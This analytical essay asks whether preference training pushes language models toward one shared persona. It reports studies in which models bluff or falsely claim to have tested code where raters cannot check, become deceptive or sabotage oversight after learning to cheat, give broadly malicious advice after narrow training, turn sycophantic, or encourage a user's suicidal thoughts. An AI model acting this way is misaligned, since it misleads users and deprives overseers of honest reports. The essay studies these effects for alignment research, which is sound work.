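The model's manner therefore changes 2.5 times as fast as its skill at any one task, although task quality has four times the weight. With K equally common types of task, the shared parameter changes faster than the parameter for any one task whenever b is greater than a/K. For ten types and weights that add up to 1, this happens when the impression's weight is above about 0.09.

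The ten task-specific parameters still receive a larger total push. A small training step raises the reward in proportion to the sum of the squared pushes, which is 40,000 for manner and 64,000 for the ten skills. Manner therefore accounts for 38% of the early improvement, nearly double its weight in the reward.

A skill that helps on every task, such as reading the prompt carefully, would also get a push of 800. By this argument, a shared manner has an advantage over skills that each help with one task, but not over general ability.

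Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed the same mechanism to explain why neural networks find general patterns when they could memorise their training examples. If two examples each have their own direction of improvement and also share one, the combined gradient is twice as strong in the shared direction as in either of the others. He tested the idea by giving random labels to some of the 60,000 images used to train a small network to read handwritten digits. Images with random labels have less in common, so the network should learn them more slowly, and it did. The experiment supports the mechanism, but a language model trained on a reward is a very different system.

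### Whether the pushes line up, and for how long

The example assumes that raters value the same impression on every task, that some of the model's traits can shift on every task at once, and that all the prompts push those traits in the same direction.

The direction matters a great deal. Suppose that each prompt's gradient for the impression has a length of 1 before weighting, and that c is the average cosine between pairs of them (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The total push from N prompts is then

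b × √(N + N(N − 1)c).

For 1,000 prompts and b = 0.2, the shared push is 200 units when c is 1, 64 when c is 0.1, and about 6 when c is 0. It matches the 80 units on each skill when c is about 0.16, so the argument doesn't require perfectly aligned gradients, but it fails if they are nearly unrelated. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison in terms of speed. With m examples, the loss falls m times faster if their gradients align fully than if they are all at right angles.

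Language models seem to have traits that a single change can shift. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes a method that records a model's internal activations while it writes some answers that show a trait and others that suppress it, then subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first. Adding the result, called a persona vector, to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This doesn't mean that preference training shifts traits in the same way.

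Persona vectors also suggest that a model's traits can change separately. Ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, were roughly independent except for opposites such as outgoing and solitary. A model could therefore become warmer without becoming more dependable. If preference training produces several traits together, that may be because raters reward each one rather than because the traits are inherently linked.

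Even if the pushes line up, they only speed up learning, and that advantage may not last. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that Chatterjee's intuition holds only at the very start of training, when the network still gets most examples wrong. Later, a few difficult examples strongly influence the gradient. Something similar should happen to a chatbot's manner. If the shared parameter works by making warm answers more likely, its push is proportional to the variance in warmth among the answers the model writes. Once nearly all of them are warm and the standard deviation has halved, the push falls from 200 to 50. Developers also often use optimisers that rescale each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which reduces the advantage of a large push.

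The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the number of tasks irrelevant in the end. For the objective that most developers use, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the reward above, this gives

policy(y | x) ∝ start(y | x) × exp(a q/β) × exp(b g/β).

If β is 0.1, making an answer one unit better at its task multiplies its odds against its rival by about 3,000, while improving the impression it makes by one unit multiplies them by only 7.4. These factors do not depend on the number of task types. Training that reached this optimum would not overweight manner, but it would apply the same factor of 7.4 on every prompt, so a common manner could emerge even if the model learned each task separately. If the push toward this manner is shared across tasks, the manner should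 also appear early and spread to tasks on which the developer never trained.

### Choosing partners by their character

People seem to face a similar pressure. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that human morality evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with. They compare this to cleaner fish, which can eat the parasites on a larger fish or cheat by eating its mucus. When a cleaner cheats, the larger fish swims to another one.

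They then imagine choosing between two partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests only when it benefits him, while Ann values doing so for its own sake. Ann is the better partner because she is less likely to cheat when cheating would pay. It therefore makes sense to look for signs of people's motives, even in small acts. In a study they describe, people were outraged by a hospital administrator who took a long time to choose between saving a boy's life and saving $1 million, even if he eventually saved the boy.

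Bob could try to hide his motives, but one mistake could ruin his reputation with everyone who hears about it. Baumard and colleagues conclude that being moral may be the most efficient way to seem moral. Robert Trivers had made a similar argument in 1971, and the economist Robert Frank in 1988.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people choose partners based on a single moral judgment. Participants read how two people had answered a dilemma in which pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five workers. One person thought that killing was simply wrong, and the other thought it was better to save five lives than one. In a study with 219 participants, each participant then played an imaginary investment game with each person. Participants entrusted 63% of their money to the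 person who refused to push the stranger and 40% to the one who would push, and 80% preferred the refuser as a partner.

Participants may have favoured people who refused to push the stranger partly because they agreed with them, since 73% of participants would also have refused. Participants who would have pushed the stranger sent about the same amount to people who refused as to people who would push. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity alone doesn't explain the preference, because these participants didn't favour people who agreed with them.

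The main result has held up, within limits. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in its replication database, lists a successful 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets. But *The costs of being consequentialist* found the effect only for dilemmas about harming one person to save others. People who thought we should help strangers as much as those close to us did not get less cooperation in the games. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) adds that earlier studies used few dilemmas and did not test whether details such as a fatal outcome affect the result.

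If raters judge chatbots in this way, a consistently trustworthy chatbot would win more comparisons, and training would produce something like Ann. The experiments make the premise plausible, since people clearly draw conclusions about character from a few lines of text. They don't support the conclusion, because the participants were choosing someone who could cost them money later, whereas a rater is marking an answer that is already complete.

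In another experiment, reported in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) had people choose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. People tended to choose the fair partner, especially when the partners' wealth was liable to change. This suggests that expectations about the future affect the choice, since fairness is a better guide than present wealth if the wealth may soon be gone. A rater who can read the finished answer has less need to predict its quality from the character behind it.

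### Reputation cancels out

A rater usually sees one exchange and doesn't remember the model from earlier ones, so bluffing on a legal question doesn't lower a model's rating on a recipe. This is an extreme case of the casual dealings that the anthropologist Christoph von Fürer-Haimendorf, quoted by Baumard and colleagues, described in larger societies. There, a man could deal with many people who didn't care how he behaved elsewhere. Among the Chenchu of India, a man has close dealings of many kinds with a few people, so his bad conduct in one affects all the others.

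Even a rater with a perfect memory could not reward a policy's reputation by comparing two of its answers. Suppose that the rater's opinion of the model adds an amount R to the score of everything it writes. The difference that decides the preference label is

[r(x, A) + R] − [r(x, B) + R] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

When a rater compares two answers from the same policy, the policy's reputation, R, cancels, leaving only the differences between the answers. Adding R to a reward model's scores would make no difference either, because raising the reward of every possible answer to a prompt by the same amount leaves the gradient unchanged. *Free to choose* explains that partner choice gets its force from the option of leaving for someone else, which this rater doesn't have.

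Suppose a model falsely claims to have tested some code, which raises its answer's task score by 0.5 and lowers the impression by 1. With the weights from the earlier example, the claim adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the reward and subtracts 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so training favours it. If the loss of trust also lowered the impression of the model's next 20 answers by 1 each, the total subtracted would be 4.2, and the claim would lower the total reward. Human reputations work more like this, but preference labels work like the first case, where the claim affects only the impression of the answer that contains it.

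The cancellation weakens the comparison with human partners, but it doesn't refute the shared-reward argument. The two answers can still make different impressions, g(A) and g(B), so training can favour the more impressive answer on each prompt. The model would then become consistent only as a by-product of being rewarded for the same manner in each answer.

In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that the weight on length was about a third as large for pairs of answers from the same model as for pairs from different models. The weight on relevance to the prompt fell slightly more, to about 30% of its cross-model value. This suggests that comparing answers from one model reduces the reward for a superficial cue, but not relative to at least one sign of task quality. The comparison is rough, because the same-model pairs came from later in the conversations and length can also be a sign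 of quality.

Reputation can still affect training by slower routes. Users may abandon a chatbot that has lied to them, and its developer may respond by changing the reward or choosing a different version of the model. A developer could also reward a whole conversation, so that an early lapse lowers the score for every answer in it. Both cases create an incentive for consistency because someone is judging more than a single answer.

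### Different requests, different manners

Raters value an impression more on some prompts than on others, but the formula gives it the same weight on every prompt. In PRISM, length was worth 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics, and 1.38 points more for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Relevance to the prompt was worth 1.43 points less on controversial topics. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between conversations as between people.

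The impression's weight can vary a lot between prompts without changing the total push on a shared parameter. If the weight is b(x) on prompt x, the push is the sum of b(x) over all the prompts. With 1,000 prompts, weights of 0.3 on half and 0.1 on the rest add up to 200, the same as a uniform weight of 0.2. The push shrinks if the weight changes sign on some prompts. If users want a warm manner on nine types of task and dislike it just as much on the tenth, the total is 900 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2, or 160. A parameter that controls warmth only on the tenth type gets a push of −20. The model would at first become warmer even where users dislike it, and learn the exception later if training lasts long enough.

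The size of the PRISM effects supports this reply for length. The average weight was 5.56 points, and it would still be about 2.8 for a prompt two standard deviations shorter than usual. The reply is weaker for warmth, which Arena's voters hardly favoured in Findeis and colleagues' data. Confident and thorough answers did well in all three datasets, so if preference training does produce one persona, it seems more likely to be thorough and confident than warm.

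A reward model could learn such exceptions from the prompts, but only if it has enough labels for each kind of request.

### Seeming good and being good

A more serious objection is that raters can reward only what they see, so training may produce a persona that seems good without being good. One reply, based on Baumard and colleagues' argument, is that a model that behaves well only where raters can check has to learn where they can check, and behaving well everywhere may be easier.

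The shared push makes this reply more precise and shows when it fails. Suppose honesty about uncertainty raises the impression by 1 where raters can check the answer and lowers it by 1 where they can't, because a bluff sounds better. If raters can check 700 of the 1,000 prompts, the shared push is 0.2 × (700 − 300) = 80 towards honesty, and the model at first becomes more honest even on the 300 that nobody can check. If raters can check only 300, the push is 80 towards bluffing, and the model at first bluffs more even where raters would catch it, so its persona is just as unified but dishonest.

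Hosking and colleagues' raters missed nearly all the factual errors in assertive answers, which suggests that bluffing is rewarded on many prompts. Tools that help raters check facts would correct individual labels, and could therefore also change which persona the reward favours overall.

People's apparent character can also differ from how they behave. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* reports that people who reject sacrificing one person to save others seem more trustworthy in a game with real money than those who accept it, but do not behave better. Participants in such games may therefore reward a moral stance that predicts little about how someone will behave.

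Some also dispute that being good is the easiest way for people to seem good. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* argues that people can manage their reputations through calculation, a wish to look good to others, and a wish to think well of themselves. A true preference for fairness would lead to sacrifices that nobody notices or requires. In *Moral Reputation*, Sperber and Baumard themselves think a separate concern for reputation has probably evolved alongside genuine moral motives.

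Preference training is even less likely to preserve good behaviour that raters don't notice. If an honest admission lowers the reward and no rater gives credit for the honesty, training will make such admissions less common as soon as the model can distinguish those prompts from others. The shared-reward argument can therefore explain why a model might show one persona, but it gives little reason to expect that persona to be good.

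### Predictions that could separate the explanations

A chatbot's consistent personality is weak evidence that a shared impression in the reward favoured one persona, because the developer may have trained that personality deliberately. Lambert calls this character training. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, says the model writes queries relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, without any human data. Lambert notes that such methods can instil any trait, good or bad.

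Tests of the shared-reward argument should therefore start from a model without character training and vary only the preference labels. The table lists four experiments for which the argument and competing explanations predict different results.

| Experiment | Prediction if a shared impression is responsible | Prediction of a rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all character training | A common manner still develops | It does not, if character training is the cause |
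| Train on nine types of task and test on a tenth | The manner also changes on the tenth | It does not, if the model learns a manner separately for each task |
| Reward warmth on half of the tasks and coldness on the other half | No common shift in warmth | Warmth still rises everywhere, if the model's existing idea of an assistant is the cause |
| Make the reward for each answer independent of conduct on other tasks | A common manner still develops | It does not, if reputation is the cause |

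Varying the number of task types would test this more quantitatively. If the 1,000 prompts came from two types of task, each skill would get a push of 400, and manner would change half as fast as either skill. If they came from 50 types, each skill would get a push of 16, and manner would change 12.5 times as fast. The exact ratios depend on the example's simple assumptions, but manner should change faster relative to each skill as the tasks become more varied. The effect should be clearest early in training.

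Researchers would need to keep answer length equal across conditions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour. An apparent change of persona could similarly result from a difference in answer length.

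Researchers could test whether the persona is good or only seems good by training models on coding tasks and letting raters see which tests the model ran on some prompts but not on others. If the shared push works as in the honesty example, the model should at first become more truthful on both kinds of prompt when raters can see the tests on most prompts, and less truthful on both when they can't. With more training, a model that can tell the two kinds apart should become honest mainly where raters can check.

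## What trained models show about a unified persona

Since 2025, several experiments have shown that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. This is consistent with the argument that a shared impression in the reward would push a model towards a single persona. However, most of these experiments used no human preference labels, so a model's traits can evidently move together for other reasons.

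### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered a striking example, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 Python coding requests with code that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using other kinds of bad answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

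Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so the result goes beyond an increase in mistakes.

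Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This tool splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features whose activity had risen sharply after training on wrong answers, then narrowed these down to the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They call one of the ten a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the copies trained on wrong answers. This is good evidence that the training had strengthened something like a character, along with that character's other bad traits.

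The change is uneven, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment was broad but varied considerably between test questions. The models' activations on those questions before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. In another of the OpenAI experiments, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

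Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, which may suggest that training switched the model back to its earlier character. This is weaker evidence of such a switch than it seems, because *An Emergent Mirage* traced similar quick recoveries largely to a difference in length between the good and bad examples.

Milder traits can be linked too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, describes the training data, which contained 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations. A language model rewrote each answer in a warmer style, with the aim of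 keeping its content the same.

The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

To check whether any retraining would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Answer length doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates either, since adjusting for it left an increase of 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test.

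Their explanation is that warm people in the training text often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to sound warm also becomes more accommodating. This fits the results for false beliefs better than it fits the rise of 4.9 points on ordinary trivia questions, where the model usually has nobody to contradict. Perhaps the warmer rewrites were also less precise than the originals.

Studies disagree on whether warm models are also easier to misuse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Cheung and Yang suspected that the training data were partly responsible. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable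 and paired them with warm, calming replies, which reduced the problem. If this holds up, the link between warmth and giving way is an association that can be weakened by examples of someone who is warm without giving way.

### Characters learned before any preference label

The emergent misalignment and warmth experiments both changed several traits at once without human labels. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their trade-off arose without explicit feedback or preference optimisation. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

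Preference labels may still have contributed, however. Before the experiments, GPT-4o and the other models had gone through their developers' training, which usually includes preference training. That training might have linked warmth with agreement, and imitating warm answers could then have activated the link. To rule this out, we need to look at base models, which have learned only to predict text.

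In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots (versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama) to play 275 characters, from gamers to oracles, and averaged each model's activations for each character over up to 1,200 answers. The main direction of variation ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay very close to the consultants' end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of the characters to the default assistant.

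When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main direction ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Many desirable traits therefore lie along a common direction. But this result depends partly on which characters and traits they chose. If the list had included more ghosts, for example, the difference between ghosts and consultants would have accounted for more of the variation.

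The Assistant Axis also leaves out much of the variation between characters. It took between 4 and 19 directions to capture 70% of that variation, and the default assistant was near the middle on most of the other directions. The three assistants also differed. Gemma's was calm and methodical, while Llama's was more patient, diplomatic and supportive.

The main directions in the base version of Gemma were almost the same as in the finished chatbot. However, Lu and colleagues ran the chatbot's answers through the base model instead of having it write its own. The base model clearly distinguished the characters in those answers, but it might not have played the assistant when writing its own.

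In a second, more relevant test, the researchers added the Assistant Axis from the chatbot versions of Gemma and Llama to the activations of the base versions, then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. For "I would describe myself as", they mentioned more traits such as friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma's completions also described someone less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's described someone less creative and curious.

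The base models had therefore linked professional helpfulness with kindness before preference training. Lu and colleagues conclude that most of the assistant's character comes from helpful people in the pretraining text, and that it acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

Research on persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that strengthen or weaken a trait, points to the same source. Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group that analysed PRISM) introduced these vectors for chatbots that had finished training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. They extracted working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these still steered the finished chatbot.

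The traits emerged at different points in pretraining. The effect of the vector for evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the effect of the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil characters are common online and easy to imitate, and that humour takes more skill. During pretraining, models seem to learn many characters, in which some traits go together and others vary independently.

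Preference training could still determine which of these characters the model adopts. Rewarding a confident, friendly manner might select a ready-made character with other traits, including some that no rater saw. The model would then have adopted this character because of the labels, though pretraining would already have linked the character's traits.

One of the OpenAI experiments shows that a reward can have this effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a model judge that rewarded wrong answers. The judge gave each answer only a score, which contains far less information than a written example, but o3-mini still became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues infer that o3-mini already had some representation of such a character, so a simple reward could easily bring it out.

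A reward model fitted to human labels also outputs only a score, so the experiment makes this step of the argument more plausible. But the judge in the experiment deliberately rewarded errors in one subject, and its scores did not depend on anyone's overall impression of an assistant.

### Example dialogues, character training and hitchhiking traits

Developers usually train a base model on example dialogues before they use any preferences, and these examples have their own style. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) compared four base models with their finished versions on eight traits. Across the seven traits other than openness, which didn't fit the pattern, the average change in a trait had a correlation of 0.79 with how strongly the training data favoured it. The training data therefore seem to matter, although seven traits is a small sample and excluding openness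 inflates the correlation.

Habits that a model learns from dialogues can also persist through preference training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked such habits through the later training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them.

Character training can also work through examples. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes it as choosing demonstrations of how a model should and should not behave.

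Even a reward that depends only on correctness can change a model's manner. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, such as how friendly it sounds, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

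Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. A trait rises if the answers that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely, whether or not the trait was the reason.

Suppose half of a model's answers are friendly, and 60% of the friendly answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A training step makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong answer 10% less likely. This multiplies the probability of a friendly answer by 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 1.02. The share of friendly answers rises from 50% to 51%, even though the training step doesn't reward friendliness.

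Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from another person. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. This makes sense for a weak model, since a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options.

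A program could have checked every answer in this experiment, yet the model still learned from the reward to defer to others. This was the only trait trained, and whether the model also became warmer or more flattering is unknown. The equation can't identify the cause in ordinary preference training either, because it holds however the covariance arises. Friendliness will rise if raters favour friendly answers because of a halo effect, but it will also rise if friendly answers really are better.

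### The GPT-4o update and the goblins

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which rewards changed its models' manner. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began rolling the update back within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

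The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

A hypothetical example shows how a modest change could tip the balance. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user lowers the primary reward by 0.3 but raises the reward from thumbs by 1. If the thumbs make up a fraction w of the total reward, agreement changes the total by

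w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.3.

This is −0.04 when w is 20% and +0.025 when w is 25%. Training would therefore discourage agreement in the first case and encourage it in the second, even though users' tastes and the primary reward are the same in both.

A thumbs-up is an overall judgment from someone rating an answer to their own message. Chatbot Arena voters are in the same position, and in the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, they were the group most inclined to prefer agreement with mistaken moral claims. The GPT-4o case is therefore the closest thing to a real example of human approval changing a model's manner on many subjects. But OpenAI made several changes at once and says only that each may have played a part. Its account includes no results for the same update without the thumbs ratings.

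It's also debatable whether a whole persona changed, because flattery, fuelling anger and encouraging rash decisions could all come from one tendency to go along with the user. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company designed the default personality to have qualities such as being useful and supportive, and that these can have unintended side effects. That would fit the link between warmth and agreement in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. OpenAI did not publish measurements of other traits, such as confidence or honesty about uncertainty, which would show how far the change went.

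After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to the training for an optional personality called Nerdy, meant to be playful and enthusiastic. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for that personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

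Answers using the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. So the model had learned to use the word mostly when using that personality. But during training, as mentions increased in answers given under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions, although the reward applied only to Nerdy answers.

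If one shared tendency had changed and the instructions set the starting point, we would expect the same proportional increase in all answers. For example, if Nerdy answers went from 40 mentions per 10,000 to 80, other answers might go from 0.5 to 1. A change in a shared tendency can therefore make a habit more common everywhere, while how often it appears still depends heavily on context.

OpenAI also found that some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins were among the example dialogues used for later training, which would have strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used such words more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

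In this case, a verbal habit spread, not a persona. The habit extended to mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but OpenAI doesn't report that the models became nerdier or more playful in general. Users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar prompted the first investigation, but OpenAI doesn't trace the overfamiliarity to the same reward. It also doesn't say that human preference labels were behind the reward for goblins.

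### Traits before and after preference training

If preference labels tie traits together, the traits should be more closely related after preference training than before. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to testing this in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave personality questionnaires to six base models and to the finished versions of the same models, and collected 27 answers to each question. They measured how well the "Big Five" personality traits predicted self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. The table gives the regression coefficients.

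| Trait | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Openness | Not significant | 15.23 |
| Extraversion | Not significant | 23.33 |
| Neuroticism | Not significant | −16.27 |

The finished models' self-descriptions are much more coherent. When a model's answers describe it as open and agreeable, they also describe it as self-controlled and calm. But their answers also varied less when the researchers repeated the questions, and less noise strengthens the measured correlations even if the link between the traits stays the same.

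The self-descriptions were also poor predictors of behaviour. Han and colleagues tested 12 finished models on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people would suggest, which is about chance level. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82%. Perhaps most finished models have learned which questionnaire answers sound good, which would make their self-reported scores on all the desirable traits rise together.

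The study also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, because its finished models had gone through various mixtures of example dialogues and preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the stages separately in OLMo-3. After each stage, they added each persona vector to the model and measured how much it increased the trait in the model's answers. Training on example dialogues weakened the effect only for impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made little further difference.

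Preference training therefore seems to have lowered evil and sycophancy together, while politeness had come from the dialogues. The researchers attribute the drop to preference pairs that penalize harmful content, so the labels may have opposed each trait separately. They also measured how easily someone can push the model into a trait, which may differ from how much the model shows that trait without being pushed.

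None of these studies trains one base model on overall preference labels and on separate labels for each quality. Two recent designs are close to this. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), each group of six RLHF runs uses the same questions, prompts and answer options, and only the reward model changes. But the reward models differ in which side of an issue they favour and for which population, not in whether an overall impression shaped the labels.

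*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that would help find the source of the coupling. It trains a Llama model on about 260,000 preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, and adjusts the reward for a single trait in each run. The adjustment is proportional to the difference between the two answers on that trait, measured from the model's own activations. If researchers raised the reward for warmth alone and the model also became more confident, the labels on confidence couldn't be the reason, because they would be the same as in an unadjusted run.

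For the full comparison, researchers would start from a base model without character training and collect two sets of labels for the same pairs of answers. In one set, each rater would choose the better answer. In the other, separate raters would judge correctness, clarity and warmth, one quality each, because a single person's impression could affect all three judgments. Another group would decide how much each quality matters for each prompt. The researchers would then train copies of the model on each set, stop when the copies had moved equally far from the starting model, and measure a range of traits on tasks outside the training data.

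Suppose training on the overall labels raised warmth by 0.5 points in replies to worried users and by 0.4 in both recipes and code reviews, while training on the separate labels raised it by 0.5 for worried users, 0.1 in recipes and 0 in code reviews. That would be good evidence that overall judgments spread a manner such as warmth to tasks that don't call for it. If warmth rose equally on all three tasks with both kinds of label, the cause would more likely lie in the model itself. The researchers would also need to train several copies on each set of labels to see whether the warmest copies also became the most confident or agreeable.

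### Manners that change and skills that don't

Trained chatbots are less consistent than the idea of a single persona suggests. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in hundreds of conversations with three chatbots. The chatbots stayed close to their usual assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI.

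The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the Assistant Axis, so the persona depends strongly on the situation. This may be reasonable, since people also speak differently to a grieving friend than to a colleague with a spreadsheet problem. But the drift could be harmful. In one conversation, a Llama model ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Across a range of roles, answers to harmful requests were worse on average when the model had moved further from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

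However, a character's distance from the assistant doesn't indicate how good the character is. The researchers found that an angel and a demon were about equally far away, though the demon was more likely to help with harmful requests. On a single axis from good to bad, they would have been at opposite ends.

Manner can also change without much effect on skill. To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant's usual place on the axis. This cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The cold models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues also kept their accuracy, though they were blunt and showed no emotion. HUMAINE's helpful but unpopular reasoning models are a similar case.

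One trait can change in a model while another that sounds closely related barely does. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable (a coefficient of 3.95), but they were hardly more likely to change their answers to moral dilemmas to match the user's opinion (0.03, not significant). Training on thousands of warm answers did make models more sycophantic, so asking a model to adopt a manner may not be enough to change the behaviour that usually accompanies it. The tasks also differ, since the moral dilemmas had no correct answer, while the users in the warmth experiments were wrong about facts.
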